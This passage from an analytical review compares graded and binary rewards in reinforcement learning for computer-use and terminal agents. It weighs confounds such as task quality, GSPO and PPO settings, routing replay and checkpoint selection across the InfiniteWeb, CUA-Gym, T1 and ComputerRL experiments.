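More tasks don't help if their quality is poor. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a general coding agent, build the websites instead of InfiniteWeb. They again trained on 600 tasks with the same GRPO settings:

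| Training websites | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 23.0% | 6.4% |
| Built by Claude Code | 25.2% | 23.7% | 5.1% |
| Built by InfiniteWeb | 31.4% | 28.7% | 10.3% |

The Claude Code websites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb, and their pages were less consistent with one another. Training on the same number of tasks from the Claude Code websites produced almost no improvement. The comparison doesn't test the effect of partial credit, but it shows how much the training environment can matter.

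The variety of applications may also matter. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a student model to imitate attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had earned a perfect score. They didn't use reinforcement learning because so many full runs would have cost too much. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 applications instead of 10 modestly improved the student's OSWorld-Verified score. Doubling the attempts in the 80 applications to 6,000 helped more.

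In this experiment, the checkers only accepted or rejected whole attempts. Automatically written checkers can therefore be useful for training even when developers ignore the partial scores.

### Other explanations for the gains

None of the InfiniteWeb or CUA-Gym experiments described here trains the same agent with both a graded reward and a binary version of it. The closest comparison is from Zhang and colleagues, who had UI-TARS-1.5-7B attempt each of 4,000 tasks four times and counted the tasks on which the attempts received different scores, since GRPO can learn only from those. Scores differed on 174 tasks under the binary reward and on 767 under the graded reward, 4.4 times as many.

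This supports the main argument for partial credit, but a usable group doesn't necessarily help training, because some of the additional differences may come from faulty checks or from event records that penalise a good route. Even with the graded reward, about 81% of the tasks gave no signal. Without a second training run, there is no way to tell how much of the seven-point gain on OSWorld-Verified depended on the additional tasks.

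#### Supervised warm-up and training settings

Before reinforcement learning, the models in CUA-Gym learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same pool of tasks. Imitation probably didn't raise the smaller model's score directly. The model scored 54.5% before imitation and about 53% after, so the whole net gain came from reinforcement learning. But imitation may have made reinforcement learning work better, for example by teaching the model the required action format.

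Instead of standard GRPO, Wang and colleagues used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant that is more stable for mixture-of-experts models. They ran 16 attempts per task. The main text gives the usual formula for the advantage, but according to the appendix, they turned off division by the group's standard deviation, a step that exaggerates small differences.

With a graded reward, that choice reduces the damage from a faulty or unimportant check. In the earlier example in which half of the successful attempts skipped the search box, it reduces the advantages from ±0.94 to ±0.0625. Part of CUA-Gym's success may come from this setting, so a developer who copied the reward but used standard GRPO might get a different result.

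The agents also learned to issue several actions in one turn, such as typing text and then pressing a key, without looking at the screen in between. This shortened attempts by 33% to 45%. The reward didn't depend on length, but attempts were limited to 100 turns, and an agent that combined actions was more likely to finish in time. The higher scores may therefore come partly from fitting more actions into the turn limit, which a success-or-failure reward would also encourage.

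#### The two T1 runs

T1 seems to offer the most direct comparison, because Yang and colleagues trained the same 122-billion-parameter base model with each kind of reward. The binary run raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 47.2%, or three more tasks out of 89. The graded run gained 14.6 points, or 13 tasks. But the runs differed in much more than the reward:

| | Binary run | Graded run |
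|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 14,601 from TMax, a public collection | 15,000 selected from a synthetic collection |
| Starting model | Base model, 43.8% | After supervised training, 49.4% |
| Critic at the start | Untrained | Trained for one epoch on the TMax tasks |
| Routing replay | No | Yes |
| Best score | 47.2% | 64.0% |

In each layer of T1, a router selects 8 of 256 groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model can make slightly different calculations and so select different experts. Training may then adjust parameters that had no part in the action. Routing replay avoids this by recording the experts selected during the attempt and using them again in training.

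Yang and colleagues list not having isolated the reward's effect as a limitation, under the heading "No single-axis reward ablation yet". They write that isolating it would take a run with binary rewards and the same tasks, starting model and routing replay.

They couldn't have used the graded reward on the TMax tasks without changing the checkers, which report only pass or fail. The tasks may also have been too easy for the model to learn much from them. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 74% of TMax tasks on its first attempt and took a median of 1.3 minutes per attempt. If T1's base model also solved many of them, rare success wasn't the main problem in the binary run, and a graded reward might have made little difference.

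A third run helps isolate the effect of task selection. It used the graded reward, the supervised starting model and a prepared critic, but trained on 37,484 synthetic tasks without the quality filter. It reached 59.9% after 70 steps. The main run was at 61.8% by then, so the filtered tasks gave it a lead of less than two tasks. The main run's later rise to 64.0% may just reflect longer training.

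The choice of checkpoint also inflates the final score somewhat. Yang and colleagues tested the main run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps and report the best result, from step 110. From step 20 to step 60, the score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%, a range they consider similar to the variation between repeated tests of one checkpoint. They tested the chosen checkpoint more than once, but picking the highest of 11 scores still favours a lucky one. The gains on the other two terminal benchmarks suggest that the improvement wasn't only the result of this selection.

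A graded reward wasn't enough by itself, either. Yang and colleagues first tried GRPO with the same reward and the same 15,000 tasks. The agent scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the main run, which used PPO, had reached 56.2% by step 10. They partly blame groups in which every attempt fails, but partial credit should make many of those groups usable. It seems more likely, as they also suggest, that GRPO did worse because it repeats a few tasks, while PPO can use each attempt on a different task. The GRPO run was short, so the agent may also have improved with more training.

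### A strong run without partial credit

Lai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a 66% relative improvement in ComputerRL's score, which implies a rise from about 29% to 48.9%. That gain is larger than any from the graded runs in the first table, but it doesn't show that the binary reward is better, because the model was different and could call functions built for each application as well as click and type. The test also used the original OSWorld, not OSWorld-Verified.

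The more useful question is how ComputerRL avoided the problem of rare success. Before reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues had several leading models attempt a collection of about 8,000 tasks and sorted the tasks by how often the models succeeded:

- If the models always succeeded, the successful attempts went straight into the training examples.
- If they sometimes succeeded, a version of the 9-billion-parameter model trained on the first examples made further attempts to provide more successes.
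- If they never succeeded, a group of strong models shared the work, with a randomly chosen model selecting each action. These mixed attempts solved some tasks that none of the models had solved alone.

The agent then learned to imitate more than 180,000 steps from successful attempts. By the time reinforcement learning began, it succeeded often enough for a binary reward to be useful. If it solved each training task 29% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The true share was probably lower because real tasks vary in difficulty, but far fewer groups would have needed a graded reward to distinguish their attempts than with an agent that succeeds 1% of the time.

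With the binary reward, progress stalled after several hundred steps as the agent's choices became less varied. Lai and colleagues then collected successful attempts from throughout the run and trained the agent to imitate a random selection of them. This made its behaviour more varied but left its score about the same, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised the score further. Partial credit might not have prevented the stall, since an agent's choices can become less varied under either kind of reward.

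ComputerRL shows that an agent can improve a great deal without partial credit if it starts with enough successful examples. Those examples must come from stronger models or people who can solve the tasks. Where such demonstrations are hard to get, a checker that recognises partial progress may be the only practical source of an early training signal.
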